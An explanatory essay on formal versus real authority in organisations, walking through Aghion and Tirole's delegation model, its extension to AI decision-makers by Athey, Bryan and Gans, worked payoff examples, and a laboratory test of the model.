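# Formal and real authority in decisions shared by humans and AI

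## The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

In the economics of organisations, *formal authority* is the right to make a decision, and *real authority* is effective control over it. The two often belong to different people. Shareholders have the right to replace a board of directors that they barely influence, the board may follow its top executives, and the executives often approve their divisions' projects with little scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole (1997), who give these examples in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model of the split and showed that a superior who can overrule her subordinate gives him less reason to gather information. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) put an AI in the superior's place and worked out when the AI, and when the person, should have the final say.

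In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test with questions on computer skills, personality, cognitive skills and situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). Just under half of the applicants were rated green. The firms encouraged recruiting managers to consider the rating but let them hire a red applicant over a green one.

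The firm here is the *principal*, the party whose payoff is at stake and who assigns the right to decide. The manager is the *agent*, who searches for information on the principal's behalf. The firm has given him formal authority over the hire, but whether he also has real authority depends on what he knows. If he has read the applications and held the interviews, he can weigh the algorithm's colour rating against his own view, and he has both kinds of authority. If he has done neither and hires whoever is rated green, he still signs the offer, but the algorithm has in effect made the choice. Economists call it *rubber-stamping* when an uninformed holder of formal authority accepts the other party's proposal.

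The firm could instead give the software the right to decide, so that its pick prevails over the manager's. When the software cannot tell the applicants apart and the firm knows nothing more, the manager's choice of candidate is rubber-stamped, so he has real authority without formal authority.

Actual decisions are less clear-cut than this. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 people had four minutes per vacancy to pick three of five candidates for interview. With no AI recommendation, or a balanced one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They could read the résumés themselves, so they were not strictly rubber-stamping, but much of the effective control had moved to the recommender even though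 they kept the right to choose. For research, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a practical standard under which a person's approval is substantive only if they can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation.

### Weber's officials and Simon's employees

Aghion and Tirole trace their approach to the German sociologist Max Weber, who wrote about bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber observed that officials do not own the offices, equipment and funds they work with, and that they answer to superiors at every level. They have little power on paper, but he thought that, given time, a trained career official would usually prevail over a minister who was only his "nominal superior" and lacked the expertise. Weber attributed this advantage to technical training and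 to the facts and files that officials acquire on the job, which only they have to hand and which they may prefer to keep secret. Bureaucratic administration, he wrote, means "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge".

Weber's remark describes ministries but does not explain when the minister prevails. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but will hold back if he is much better informed and their aims do not clash too badly. Expertise alone would not protect an official's decision if the minister had good reason to fear his aims.

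The notion of formal authority has a separate source, Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which compared two ways of obtaining someone's labour. Under a sales contract, the parties agree in advance on what the worker will do and at what price. Under an employment contract, as Raith restates the idea in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work* (2021), the worker accepts a wage and in return lets the employer choose his actions. Simon said that a boss exercises authority over a worker when the worker permits her to select his behaviour, which he will generally do only within limits that Simon called the "area of acceptance". The employer can adapt the task once she sees what is needed, but *Use and Abuse of Authority* (Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt, 2012) points out that she can also abuse this freedom. According to *The Economics of Contracts* (2002), Simon's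 was the first mathematical model of an authority relationship.

Aghion and Tirole adopted Simon's definition and widened it. Raith distinguishes authority over people, which is Simon's sense, from the looser sense many economists now use, a right to make decisions in general. The models of 1997 and 2020 use the looser sense, applied to the right to pick a project. They also specify how the holder of that right learns which project to pick, and at whose expense, which Simon's definition leaves open.

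### Projects that look alike

Both models use the same decision problem, in which there are several possible projects and at most one can go ahead. In the hiring case, each project is an applicant. All the projects look the same at first, but one is best for the principal, another may be best for the agent, and at least one would do serious harm. Doing nothing is also possible and gives both parties a payoff of zero.

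The principal gets a payoff *B* from her favourite project, and the agent gets *b* from his. The agent's payoff is a private benefit, such as an easier working life, a useful skill, or a better reputation. The symbols α (alpha) and β (beta) measure *congruence*, the degree to which each party benefits from the other's favourite. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets αB, a share α of her best payoff. If the principal's favourite goes ahead, the agent gets βb, a share β of his. Both shares are greater than zero and at most one.

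Hiring is one case where the favourites would differ. Miller (2020), writing about the AI model for Stanford's business school, describes a scenario in which managers prefer, knowingly or not, to hire people who look like them, while the organization wants to reduce that bias.

A standing example puts numbers on the symbols: B = 100, α = 0.9, b = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| Project | Payoff to the principal (the firm) | Payoff to the agent (the manager) |
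|---|---|---|
| Principal's favourite | B = 100 | βb = 0.4 |
| Agent's favourite | αB = 90 | b = 0.8 |
| Harmful project | a loss of more than 190 | a loss of more than 1.2 |
| No project | 0 | 0 |

Each column has its own scale, so the manager's 0.8 is comparable with the burden of his own effort but not with the firm's 100. The firm loses a tenth of its best payoff when the manager gets his way, while the manager loses half of his when the firm gets its way.

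The losses in the third row are set so that nobody should want to choose blindly. This can be checked using the *expected payoff*, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. With three look-alike projects, a blind pick has a one-third chance of choosing each. The firm's expected payoff is therefore one third of the total of 100 plus 90 minus the loss, which is negative once the loss exceeds 190. For the manager, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1.2. The assumption is probably too strong for the jobs that Hoffman and colleagues studied, since hiring a random call-centre applicant is seldom so much worse than leaving the job unfilled. It fits the hiring of a finance director or a surgeon better.

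The risk of a harmful choice makes an uninformed party depend on an informed one. A firm that knows nothing about the applicants will not pick one. But if the manager has done his research and recommends someone, the firm accepts, because it can expect 90 from his favourite and zero from hiring nobody. An uninformed manager who receives the firm's favourite from the screening system accepts for the same reason, since 0.4 is better than nothing. He would rather admit that he does not know than recommend someone blindly, because he could end up with the harmful applicant.

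Aghion and Tirole also describe a special case in which α can be read as the probability that both parties favour the same project. Only two projects matter in this case, one paying the principal B and the other nothing, and likewise for the agent. α and β must then be equal, so when they are 0.9 and 0.5, they have to be read as shares.

### What it costs to find out

The agent must work to learn what the projects are worth. The models define his *effort*, *e*, as the probability that he learns the payoffs. With probability 1 − *e*, he learns nothing. He alone bears the cost of effort, *g(e)*, which rises more steeply as *e* approaches 1.

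In the running example, g(e) = e²/2, so a 0.5 chance of becoming informed costs the manager 0.125. How hard he searches depends on the *marginal cost*, the cost of a little more effort. Raising e from 0.50 to 0.51 costs him about 0.005, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 costs about 0.008. He searches harder as long as the extra expected benefit is larger than this extra cost, and he stops where they are equal. Aghion and Tirole assume that marginal cost grows without limit as e approaches one, so nobody chooses e = 1. The formula e²/2 lacks that property, but with b at 0.8 the reward is too small for the manager to choose e = 1.

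*E* is the probability that the superior learns the payoffs. In the 1997 model, she raises it by spending her own time and attention, at a rising cost like the agent's. Athey and colleagues let an AI do the learning. Its E is given and known to everyone, and running it adds no further cost. E is then the AI's *reliability*, in a narrower sense than the everyday one. An AI with E = 0.7 finds the principal's favourite project seven times in ten and finds nothing the other three times. It never gives a wrong answer, whereas the colour-coded test surely sometimes did. Athey and colleagues consider mistaken recommendations only in an extension.

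### What a contract can settle and what a report can prove

A firm cannot write the right choice into the manager's contract, because neither party can describe the projects beforehand. Nobody can write "hire the third applicant" before the applications have come in. *The Firm*, an economics textbook unit, similarly explains that employment contracts leave out what the employer really cares about, how hard and how well the employee works, because nobody can verify it. So the contract settles who will choose and leaves open what that person will choose. Aghion and Tirole report that the inability to describe projects beforehand matters less than it might seem. In earlier work, they let the parties describe the projects in advance, without knowing the payoffs, and found that under weak assumptions the best contract still only assigned authority, possibly by lot.

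That finding requires an agent whom money does not motivate. In the basic model, the agent receives a fixed wage, either because he dreads any risk to his income or because a contract cannot refer to the principal's gain. The principal therefore cannot offer him a bonus for good hires and has to motivate him with the right to decide. This is a strong restriction, which Aghion and Tirole relax later in their paper.

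Information is *hard* if the other party can verify it without effort once she has it, and *soft* if she can only treat it as a suggestion. Hoffman and colleagues apply this distinction to hiring, where a firm can verify a test score directly but not a manager's impression from an interview. Aghion and Tirole's basic results from 1997 hold for both kinds, while Athey and colleagues assume that all reports are verifiable. Hard information can give an uninformed superior some power over her subordinate. If one of the projects he might propose would lose her money, she can refuse to approve his proposal until he shows evidence that it is not that project. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that her formal authority has some effect in such a case.

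### The order of moves

Events run in the same order in both models.

1. The principal assigns formal authority.
2. The agent chooses how hard to search, and the superior or the AI searches too. Neither side yet knows what the other has found.
3. The party without formal authority reports to the party that has it, and may leave out whatever it likes.
4. The holder of formal authority chooses a project, or none.

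In the 1997 model, either the superior or the subordinate holds the right to decide. In the AI version, either the AI holds it (*AI authority*) or the human does (*human authority*). Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who waits for the agent's report before investigating the matter herself, and they find essentially the same results. They note that waiting can be dangerous, since thesis examiners who start only when the thesis arrives then have to pass it for lack of time. The party without the right to decide can exert influence at the third step. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) locates the real authority of AI systems there, because a system that proposes the options can gain control even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

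If neither side has learned anything, no project goes ahead. If only one side has, its favourite project goes ahead, whoever has the right to decide. Formal authority changes the outcome only when both are informed, which happens with probability e × E. In the running example, the firm then gets 100 and the manager 0.4 if the firm decides, or 90 and 0.8 if the manager does. The manager chooses his effort at the second step, already knowing who has the right to decide.

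## Why the power to overrule weakens a subordinate's search

A superior who has kept the right to decide uses it whenever she knows which project suits her best. The agent then gets βb, however hard he has searched. His findings matter only when she has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Aghion and Tirole built their argument on this fact.

Suppose for now that the superior's knowledge costs her nothing, for instance because it comes from long experience. If she keeps the right to decide, the expected payoffs are:

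- Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB
- Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The first term in each line covers the case in which she is informed and picks her favourite. The second covers the case in which only he is informed and she rubber-stamps his proposal. If she delegates, so that he decides and she cannot reverse him, the payoffs become:

- Superior: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

His knowledge now takes priority, and hers matters only when he has found nothing.

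The agent searches until his marginal cost, written g′(e), equals what a little more effort brings in. Under a superior who has kept the right, being informed is worth b to him, but only when she is ignorant, so he stops where

(1 − E)b = g′(e).

Under delegation, being informed secures him b in every case. If he is not informed, he can still fall back on her suggestion, which is worth βb to him and arrives with probability E. The gain from knowing is b minus that fallback, and he stops where

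(1 − βE)b = g′(e).

The reward in the second condition is larger by (1 − β)Eb, the chance that she is informed multiplied by what he loses when she overrules him. Because marginal cost rises with effort, a larger reward leads him to put in more effort. The difference disappears if β = 1, because he then likes her favourite as much as his own and loses nothing when she overrules him.

### The result in numbers

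If the superior in the running example is informed half the time, E = 0.5. The cost of effort is e²/2, so the marginal cost is e. The agent's effort is then (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.4 if she keeps the right to decide, and (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.6 if she delegates it.

If the superior keeps the right, she expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 from her own choices and 0.5 × 0.4 × 90 = 18 from his proposals, for a total of 68. If she delegates, she expects 0.6 × 90 = 54 from his choices and 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20 from her suggestions, which he accepts when he has found nothing, for a total of 74. She therefore does better by giving up the right.

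The difference of 6 is a gain of 8 minus a loss of 2. If his effort had stayed at 0.4, both parties would have been informed with probability 0.2, and in those cases she would have received 90 instead of 100. Delegation would then have reduced her expected payoff by 2. Aghion and Tirole call this the loss of control. But his effort rises by 0.2, and each time he succeeds where he would have failed, she gets 90 instead of the 50 she could expect from her own knowledge. This gain in initiative raises her expected payoff by 8.

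If α falls to 0.6, his favourite is worth only 60 to her. His effort does not change, because α appears in neither of his conditions. The loss of control grows to 0.2 × 40 = 8, while the extra initiative adds only 0.2 × 10 = 2. She gets 62 if she keeps the right and 56 if she delegates, so she should keep it. The two arrangements are equally good for her at α = 0.75.

| With E = 0.5 | Superior keeps the right | Superior delegates |
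|---|---|---|
| Agent's effort | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Superior's payoff, α = 0.9 | 68 | 74 |
| Superior's payoff, α = 0.6 | 62 | 56 |
| Agent's payoff after the cost of effort | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The agent prefers delegation in both cases, although he works harder under it.

### Which decisions to hand over

According to Aghion and Tirole, a superior whose knowledge does not depend on current search should keep the right to decide if E is at least α. Her payoff under delegation is EB + e(α − E)B. If E is larger than α, the second term is negative, so she is worse off when the agent learns more, because he replaces her chance E of getting B with a certain αB, which is worth less. She would prefer him to know nothing, so she might as well decide herself. They suggest that this is why firms hold on to decisions about their "core competencies", the activities they know best from experience.

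The rule identifies some, but not all, of the decisions she should keep. The table shows that she should keep the right when α = 0.6 and E = 0.5, even though the rule does not apply there. When α = 0.9, she should delegate in the standing example until E reaches 0.875, slightly before the rule takes effect.

A higher β also favours keeping the right to overrule, even though β measures how well the superior's choices suit the agent, because an agent who trusts her has less to gain from being independent. When β rises from 0.5 to 0.9, his effort under delegation drops from 0.6 to 0.44, while his effort under her authority stays at 0.4. Delegation then gives her 67.6, just short of the 68 she gets by keeping the right.

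Besides encouraging initiative, delegation can give employees control over things they care about. Clothing, hairstyle and life outside work matter a great deal to them, but the right to choose these hardly affects how much anyone finds out. An employer who leaves such choices to her staff can pay them less or ask for authority over something else. Aghion and Tirole show that, if effort is held fixed, she should keep the decisions for which the value of control to her, B(1 − α), is high relative to its value to the employee, b(1 − β). The amounts of effort don't affect this comparison, because authority matters only when both are informed, and her loss and the employee's gain from delegating rise in the same proportion with the probability of that.

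These predictions fit some familiar patterns in how companies delegate decisions. Head offices have traditionally kept control of advertising, union bargaining and long-term investment, where a division manager's preferred choice can harm other divisions or his successors. They often delegate manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment, whose effects stay mostly within the division. Aghion and Tirole cite these patterns as reasons to think the theory is realistic, but say that conclusive evidence would need more thorough studies.

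### The superior's own search

So far the superior's knowledge has been free. In the full 1997 model she pays for it with effort of her own, at a cost G(E). If she keeps the right, being informed gives her B, while being uninformed leaves her with αB whenever the agent has something to propose. She searches until

(1 − αe)B = G′(E).

When the agent works harder, the left-hand side of her condition falls, because she can rely on his proposals. The agent's condition, (1 − E)b = g′(e), has the same form. The more she knows, the less his knowledge is worth to him. Economists call such efforts *substitutes*, because more of one reduces the return on the other. If she delegates, her findings count only when he has none, so her condition becomes (1 − e)B = G′(E) and she searches less.

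Suppose her search cost is 64E². If she keeps the right, both conditions hold at E = 0.5 and e = 0.4, the figures used above, but subtracting her search cost of 16 reduces her payoff from 68 to 52. If she delegates, her effort falls to about 0.23, his rises to about 0.71, and her payoff after search costs is 67. Much of the benefit of delegation now comes from the attention she saves. With α = 0.6, she gets about 44 by keeping the right and 46 by delegating, which reverses the earlier ranking. The earlier result of 62 against 56 therefore applies to a superior who has no search cost, like the AI in the model by Athey and colleagues.

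Aghion and Tirole argue that a company's head office should demand a higher return from activities it runs itself than from those it delegates. A project's rate of return doesn't include the time that senior managers spend on it, because nobody charges for that time.

### Why ordinary monitoring works differently

The claim that closer attention makes people work less may sound wrong because, in standard models of monitoring, closer inspection improves behavior. The superior in these models checks for an act that both sides already know to be wrong, such as a taxpayer hiding income, a borrower defaulting when he could repay, or a manager embezzling. People behave better under closer inspection because they are more likely to be caught.

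In the authority model, nobody knows the right project until someone has looked for it. What the superior learns lets her replace the agent's project with her own, but does not show her whether he searched. Once she replaces his project, his work no longer affects the outcome or his reward. Aghion and Tirole observe that her effort therefore worsens performance measurement, whereas in a monitoring model it improves measurement.

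Firms commonly check an employee for misconduct and also reconsider his decisions. A firm can check whether a recruiting manager took a bribe from an applicant without weakening his incentive to read applications, but it does weaken that incentive if it interviews the applicants again and substitutes its own choice. The theory gives no reason to inspect less for known kinds of misconduct.

### Why a superior can gain from knowing less

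Greater knowledge helps the superior directly but also discourages the agent, and the indirect harm to the superior can outweigh the benefit. In the standing example with free information, a superior who never learned anything would face an agent with effort 0.8 and get 0.8 × 90 = 72. A superior who is informed half the time gets 68 if she keeps the right to decide.

Economists had found before 1997 that information can hurt the party who has it. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) showed that a principal who can easily learn about an agent's performance may find it harder to commit to threats. If she can tell that a capable agent had bad luck, she will want to keep him, so he has less reason to fear a poor result. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this work and present the two-way link between authority and information as their own contribution.

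A superior cannot credibly promise to stay ignorant. Suppose she promises to spend her afternoons playing golf, the agent believes her, and he chooses an effort of 0.8. Her first bit of search would then bring in (1 − 0.72) × 100 = 28 per unit of E, at almost no cost. Since the cost of search is 64E², she would keep searching until she was informed about 22% of the time. The agent can work this out, so he doesn't believe the promise. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that the cost of search already includes the value of whatever else she could do with her time, such as playing golf.

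Overload solves the problem because it leaves her too little time to interfere, so she does not have to promise to leave the agent alone. If other duties double her cost of search to 128E², her effort settles at about E = 0.15 and the agent's at about e = 0.68. Her payoff after the cost of search is then 64, up from 52 before that cost doubled.

Aghion and Tirole extend this to a superior with *m* subordinates, who share her attention and each cost the firm a fixed amount. Adding a subordinate affects profit in two ways. He brings in his own projects and takes up some of her time. He also leaves her less time for the others, which encourages them to search. At the best team size the two effects add up to zero, and since the second is always a gain, the first must be a loss. Judged on his own, the last person hired earns the firm less than the combined value of his overheads and the attention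 he takes up. The ideal firm is overloaded in this sense, and a manager who considered only that person's own contribution would wrongly dismiss him.

The same trade-off also arises over time. A superior who hires slowly gets better at supervising the people she has and may stifle them, while one who hires quickly stays overloaded and loses control. The argument for overwork holds only when her subordinates' aims are close enough to hers. At α = 0.6, the proposals she approves without checking would do her far more harm.

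### Reputation, urgency and several superiors

The calculation for delegation assumed that the superior cannot take the decision back, which many organisations cannot guarantee. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that formal authority always stays with the head of an organisation, because she can reverse whatever her subordinates decide. On their account, she can delegate only informally, through a *relational contract*, an understanding that both sides respect because breaking it would damage their future dealings.

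In the standing example, when both are informed and the agent picks his favourite, the superior could gain 10 by breaking the understanding and reversing him. If she does, he will expect it again, his effort will return to 0.4, and she will lose 6 in expected payoff on every later decision. She therefore has good reason to keep her word if she expects many more such decisions, but not if she is about to leave the firm.

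Aghion and Tirole describe a narrower promise, to intervene only when it matters. A patient superior who deals with a series of agents can become known for reversing projects that would lose money and letting second-best ones pass. This differs from rubber-stamping, because she knows that a better project exists and still doesn't intervene. Making decisions difficult to reverse can have a similar effect, because she will then reverse them only when the stakes are high. Legislatures can remove a president by impeachment, and shareholders can replace managers through a takeover, but both are too difficult to use for everyday disagreements.

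Time pressure also shifts real authority to the agent. Suppose the superior starts checking only after she receives the agent's proposal, and the product will become obsolete on a known date. Each month of checking costs her that month's profit on his version. If she finds her own favourite, she gains the difference between the two profits for the rest of the product's life. With α = 0.9, she gives up 90 a month while she checks, for the chance of an extra 10 a month afterwards. The shorter the product's remaining life, the sooner she stops checking, and if α is high enough, she approves the proposal unread. An agent whose project she would dislike may be tempted to submit it late, though that might make her suspicious of late proposals.

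If several owners share the profit, each gains less from checking and may leave it to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that, under a quadratic cost of search, this free-riding weakens oversight and strengthens the agent's initiative. If instead each owner can easily learn a fixed amount but very little beyond it, more owners mean better oversight and possibly less initiative. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) applied the idea to company ownership in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, arguing that tight shareholder control can be efficient once a decision has come up but harmful beforehand, because managers who expect it show less initiative. Scattered shareholdings, often criticised for leaving managers unsupervised, therefore also have the benefit of encouraging initiative.

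Superiors who disagree with one another are harder to analyse, and Aghion and Tirole reach no general conclusion about whether they raise or lower the agent's initiative. If each superior has a veto, the agent's proposal is more likely to fail, and each has more reason to investigate for herself. If they decide together, the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

### What the agent keeps to himself

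The agent may know something useful before either side starts to search, such as which few applicants deserve serious attention. If he tells the superior, her search becomes easier and she will be informed more often. Whether he tells her depends on who has the right to decide.

If she has the power to overrule him, he gets βb when she becomes informed and b with probability e when she does not. His expected payoff therefore changes at the rate (β − e)b as E, the probability that she becomes informed, rises, and he withholds what he knows if β is below e. In the running example at E = 0.5, β is 0.5 and his effort e is 0.4, so he would tell her. If she had been informed only 30% of the time, his effort would have been 0.56 and he would have kept quiet. Hard-working agents with poorly informed superiors are therefore the ones who withhold information, because they have the most real authority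 to lose.

An agent who holds the right to decide has no such worry. His superior's findings cannot hurt him, and they can help him when he has none of his own, so he gains from a better-informed superior at the rate (1 − e)βb, which is never negative. Delegation therefore improves communication when the two sides' aims differ widely.

The ranking can reverse if explaining takes time and effort. An independent agent who is almost sure to find the answer himself gains little from helping his superior, so he may not bother. A subordinate who likes his superior's choices may still find it worthwhile to explain. Aghion and Tirole also doubt that an independent agent who responded to money would always be so open. He might hide that both sides favour the same project in order to demand payment for agreeing to it.

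### Does the result survive other assumptions?

In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the agent does not respond to pay. They relax this assumption by letting the superior pay him a bonus when she gets her best result. The bonus increases his real authority because it gives him more reason to search and leaves her with less profit to protect, so she checks less. If the bonus is large enough, he recommends her favourite instead of his own. Aghion and Tirole use this to explain why General Electric in the 1980s ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses, while its head office was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure.

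But money does not remove the discouragement. The agent's reward for being informed grows, but he still receives it only when the superior is ignorant, so the factor 1 − E stays in his condition. A more serious challenge comes from Bester and Krähmer (2008), in *Delegation and incentives*. They studied an agent who exerts effort after the project is chosen, and whose effort depends on both his pay and the project. They found that a principal who takes his effort into account is less willing to delegate, and that she should never delegate if the agent has limited liability, meaning that she cannot make him pay for failures. Their agent carries out a project, whereas Aghion and Tirole's searches for one. In a job that requires both, the case for delegation is weaker than the figure of 74 suggests.

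Congruence has to be positive as well. If the agent's favourite project usually lost the superior money, she would not approve a proposal she could not check, and an agent who expected a refusal would have little reason to search. Delegation would be even worse, because he would carry out the losing project.

A referee of the 1997 paper found a related difficulty. Suppose there is another project whose payoffs the agent knows without searching. It benefits him more than the superior's favourite would, but it loses her money. For example, a recruiting manager might have an unqualified cousin who needs a job. If the manager has the right to decide and learns nothing about the other applicants, he hires the cousin. He therefore gains from searching only the difference in value to him between his favourite applicant and the cousin. If the cousin is worth 0.6 to him, his effort under delegation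 is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, half what it would be if the firm kept the right to decide.

Aghion and Tirole reply that no sensible contract would leave that option open. If both sides know about the project in advance, the contract can rule it out, as firms do when they forbid managers to hire relatives. If its payoffs become known only later, the superior can keep a veto for that case alone. Either way, the agent loses his comfortable alternative, and delegation again raises his effort. The reply is convincing as long as the superior can recognise the bad project. Neither remedy would stop an agent from hiring his cousin if he alone knew they were related.

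The result depends most on the assumption that learning is all or nothing. In the basic model, an informed superior has found the best project for her, so the agent's work cannot improve on it. In *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control* (Rantakari, 2010), both parties can come up with ideas and work to improve them. A manager who contributes nothing will approve almost anything, so her employee pursues his pet projects. Once she has ideas of her own, he works harder because he has to produce something she will like better. If she becomes too involved, he gives up because his idea is unlikely to win. The organisation does worst when the manager is involved enough to discourage her employee but not good enough to produce strong ideas herself.

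In the version published in 2012, Rantakari concludes that initiative is greatest when the manager keeps formal authority and takes a limited part in the work. This conclusion reverses the advice to delegate but preserves the warning against too much involvement. It also implies that real authority is harder to measure, because an employee whose ideas are always accepted may seem to be in charge when he has been choosing ideas that his manager will like. Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warned that subordinates do not propose ideas they expect to be overruled.

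A superior's knowledge can also be useful to the agent. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) begins with Apple's designers, who described Steve Jobs's constant interventions as motivating even though he once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box. In the paper's model, the agent finds an idea without knowing how good it is, and the superior then investigates what it is worth to each of them. She may reject an idea that he would have wanted, but she may also stop one that would have harmed them both.

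Suppose a designer and his superior have the same interests, and that 70% of his ideas would bring him a gain of 1 and the other 30% a loss of 1. Without a check, an idea is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to him on average. If she finds and rejects all the bad ones, the average rises to 0.7, and he has more reason to look for ideas. Orzach and Quist show that when the superior keeps the right to overrule, her search encourages the agent if the ideas she would reject are on average bad for him, and discourages him if they are on average good for him. If she delegates, she has less reason to investigate, and he may lose a check he valued. They also find that superiors who choose to delegate do so only where it motivates the agent. Aghion and Tirole's account can therefore be right about firms that delegate but wrong about those whose managers are most closely involved.

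The basic model also doesn't let the agent choose what to learn about. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, studied an expert who can investigate either what is best for himself or what is best for the decision maker. If he has the right to decide, he learns what suits him and does it. If he can only advise, the decision maker will discount advice based on what suits him, which gives him a reason to learn things that are useful to both. Deimen and Szalay identify conditions under which he does so and she does better to keep the right to decide and take his advice.

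## A laboratory test of the authority model

Aghion and Tirole supported their theory with patterns in how companies delegate. But company records rarely show how hard a manager searched or what his favourite project was worth to him, so they cannot show whether his boss's power to overrule him discouraged him from searching. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the gains and costs and can record effort directly. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model into a computer game played for money. In all, 504people, mostly students in Zurich, played the game or one of several variants.

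### Thirty-six cards

In each round, a principal and an agent had to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and gave both players 10 points, which represented doing nothing. The other 35 lay face down in random order. One red card gave the principal 40 points, one blue card gave the agent 40, and the remaining 33 gave nothing. A random face-down card would have earned about 2 points on average, so neither player had a reason to guess.

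The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or hand it to the agent for that round, and she could not take it back. Each player then chose an effort between 0 and 100, in steps of five, which was that player's percentage chance of learning where every card lay. Effort, written as a fraction *e*, cost 25*e*² points, so a 50% chance cost 6.25 points. The player without the right to decide could recommend one card, but this information was soft, meaning that an uninformed decider could not check the card's value.

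Participants kept the same role for ten rounds and had a randomly chosen partner in each, so they had little chance to form the informal understandings that Baker and colleagues describe. In nearly all sessions, agents chose an effort level for each arrangement before learning which one the principal had chosen. One session did not use this method, and its results were no different.

The four versions of the game, or treatments, differed in how much each player got from the other's favourite card. That card paid either player 20 points in LOW and 35 in HIGH. In PHIGH, the principal got 35 from the agent's favourite, while the agent got only 20 from the principal's. PLOW reversed these numbers. Both players could have 10 points without searching, so congruence is a player's gain above 10 from the other's favourite, as a share of the gain above 10 from their own. In LOW, the principal gained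 10 from the agent's favourite, the blue card, and 30 from her own, the red one, so α was one third. In HIGH, α was 25/30, or about 0.83. PHIGH, with α at 0.83 and β at 0.33, comes closest to the standing example.

The predictions are *Nash equilibria*, pairs of efforts at which neither player could gain by changing only their own. If the principal kept control in LOW, the predicted efforts were 55 for her and 25 for the agent. She could expect 16.5 points from her own discoveries, 1.1 from his recommendations and the basic 10, minus 7.6 for the cost of searching. These rounded figures give a total of about 20.1. She could expect only 17.3 if she delegated, so she would do better by keeping control. In HIGH, the predicted efforts if she kept control were 45 for her and 35 for the agent, and she could expect 23.3 points, compared with 24.0 if she delegated.

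### Who kept control

The model predicted the final choice very accurately. Informed principals with formal authority picked their own favourite every time, and informed agents with formal authority did so 97.3% of the time. When the person with formal authority was uninformed, principals followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases and agents followed the principal's in 96.5%. Subordinates who had found nothing nearly always recommended the face-up card.

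The decision to delegate fitted the model less well. The table gives the principal's payoffs in points.

| Treatment | Predicted payoff: keeps / delegates | Actual payoff: keeps / delegates | Delegation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 20.1 / 17.3 | 19.0 / 15.0 | 13.9% |
| PLOW | 20.1 / 17.2 | 18.3 / 17.6 | 16.3% |
| HIGH | 23.3 / 24.0 | 19.1 / 24.9 | 35.5% |
| PHIGH | 23.3 / 25.6 | 18.4 / 26.6 | 42.7% |

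Principals delegated more often when the agent's favourite was worth more to them, as the theory implies, but they delegated in only about 40% of the cases where it was the better choice under the model. The actual advantage of delegating in HIGH was much larger than the predicted advantage of only 0.7 points, because principals who kept control earned less than predicted. Principals who delegated earned 30% more than those who kept control in HIGH, and 45% more in PHIGH.

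Fehr and colleagues asked every principal how much effort she expected from the agent under each arrangement and calculated her expected payoffs from her answers, because comparing the two groups' earnings does not show what a reluctant principal expected to gain. By their own estimates, principals who kept control would have earned more in 68% of those decisions in HIGH and 92% in PHIGH if they had delegated and then searched sensibly. If they had delegated and not searched at all, they would still have earned more in 47% of the decisions in HIGH and 75% in PHIGH. About half of the refusals to delegate in HIGH therefore made sense for a principal who meant to stop searching once she had delegated. Most refusals in PHIGH did not make sense even then, and they also hurt the agents, who earned 15.9 points when the principal kept control and 18.1 when she delegated.

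Inexperience explains only part of the reluctance to delegate. In a version of PHIGH with 50 rounds and a larger predicted gain from delegating, the delegation rate rose at first and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% over the last 25 rounds. By then most principals were consistently either keeping control or delegating.

### How hard people searched

The next table puts the effort of the player with the right to decide first and the subordinate's effort second.

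| Treatment | Principal decides: predicted | Principal decides: actual | Agent decides: predicted | Agent decides: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 55 / 25 | 66.1 / 14.3 | 55 / 25 | 68.3 / 16.2 |
| PLOW | 55 / 25 | 55.7 / 22.8 | 45 / 35 | 68.1 / 16.5 |
| HIGH | 45 / 35 | 48.2 / 26.5 | 45 / 35 | 58.7 / 19.6 |
| PHIGH | 45 / 35 | 58.2 / 17.3 | 55 / 25 | 65.1 / 20.7 |

Agents worked much harder when they had the right to decide, and the difference was roughly two to three times what the model predicted. In HIGH, delegation raised the agent's effort from 26.5 to 58.7, whereas the model predicted a rise from 35 to 45. Delegation therefore did produce the gain in initiative that makes it worthwhile in the 1997 model.

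Part of the gap arose because deciders searched too much. Given their beliefs about the other player, 66% of principals' efforts and 77% of agents' efforts were above the most profitable level, and nearly half were above it by at least 15 points. This excess did not shrink over the ten rounds.

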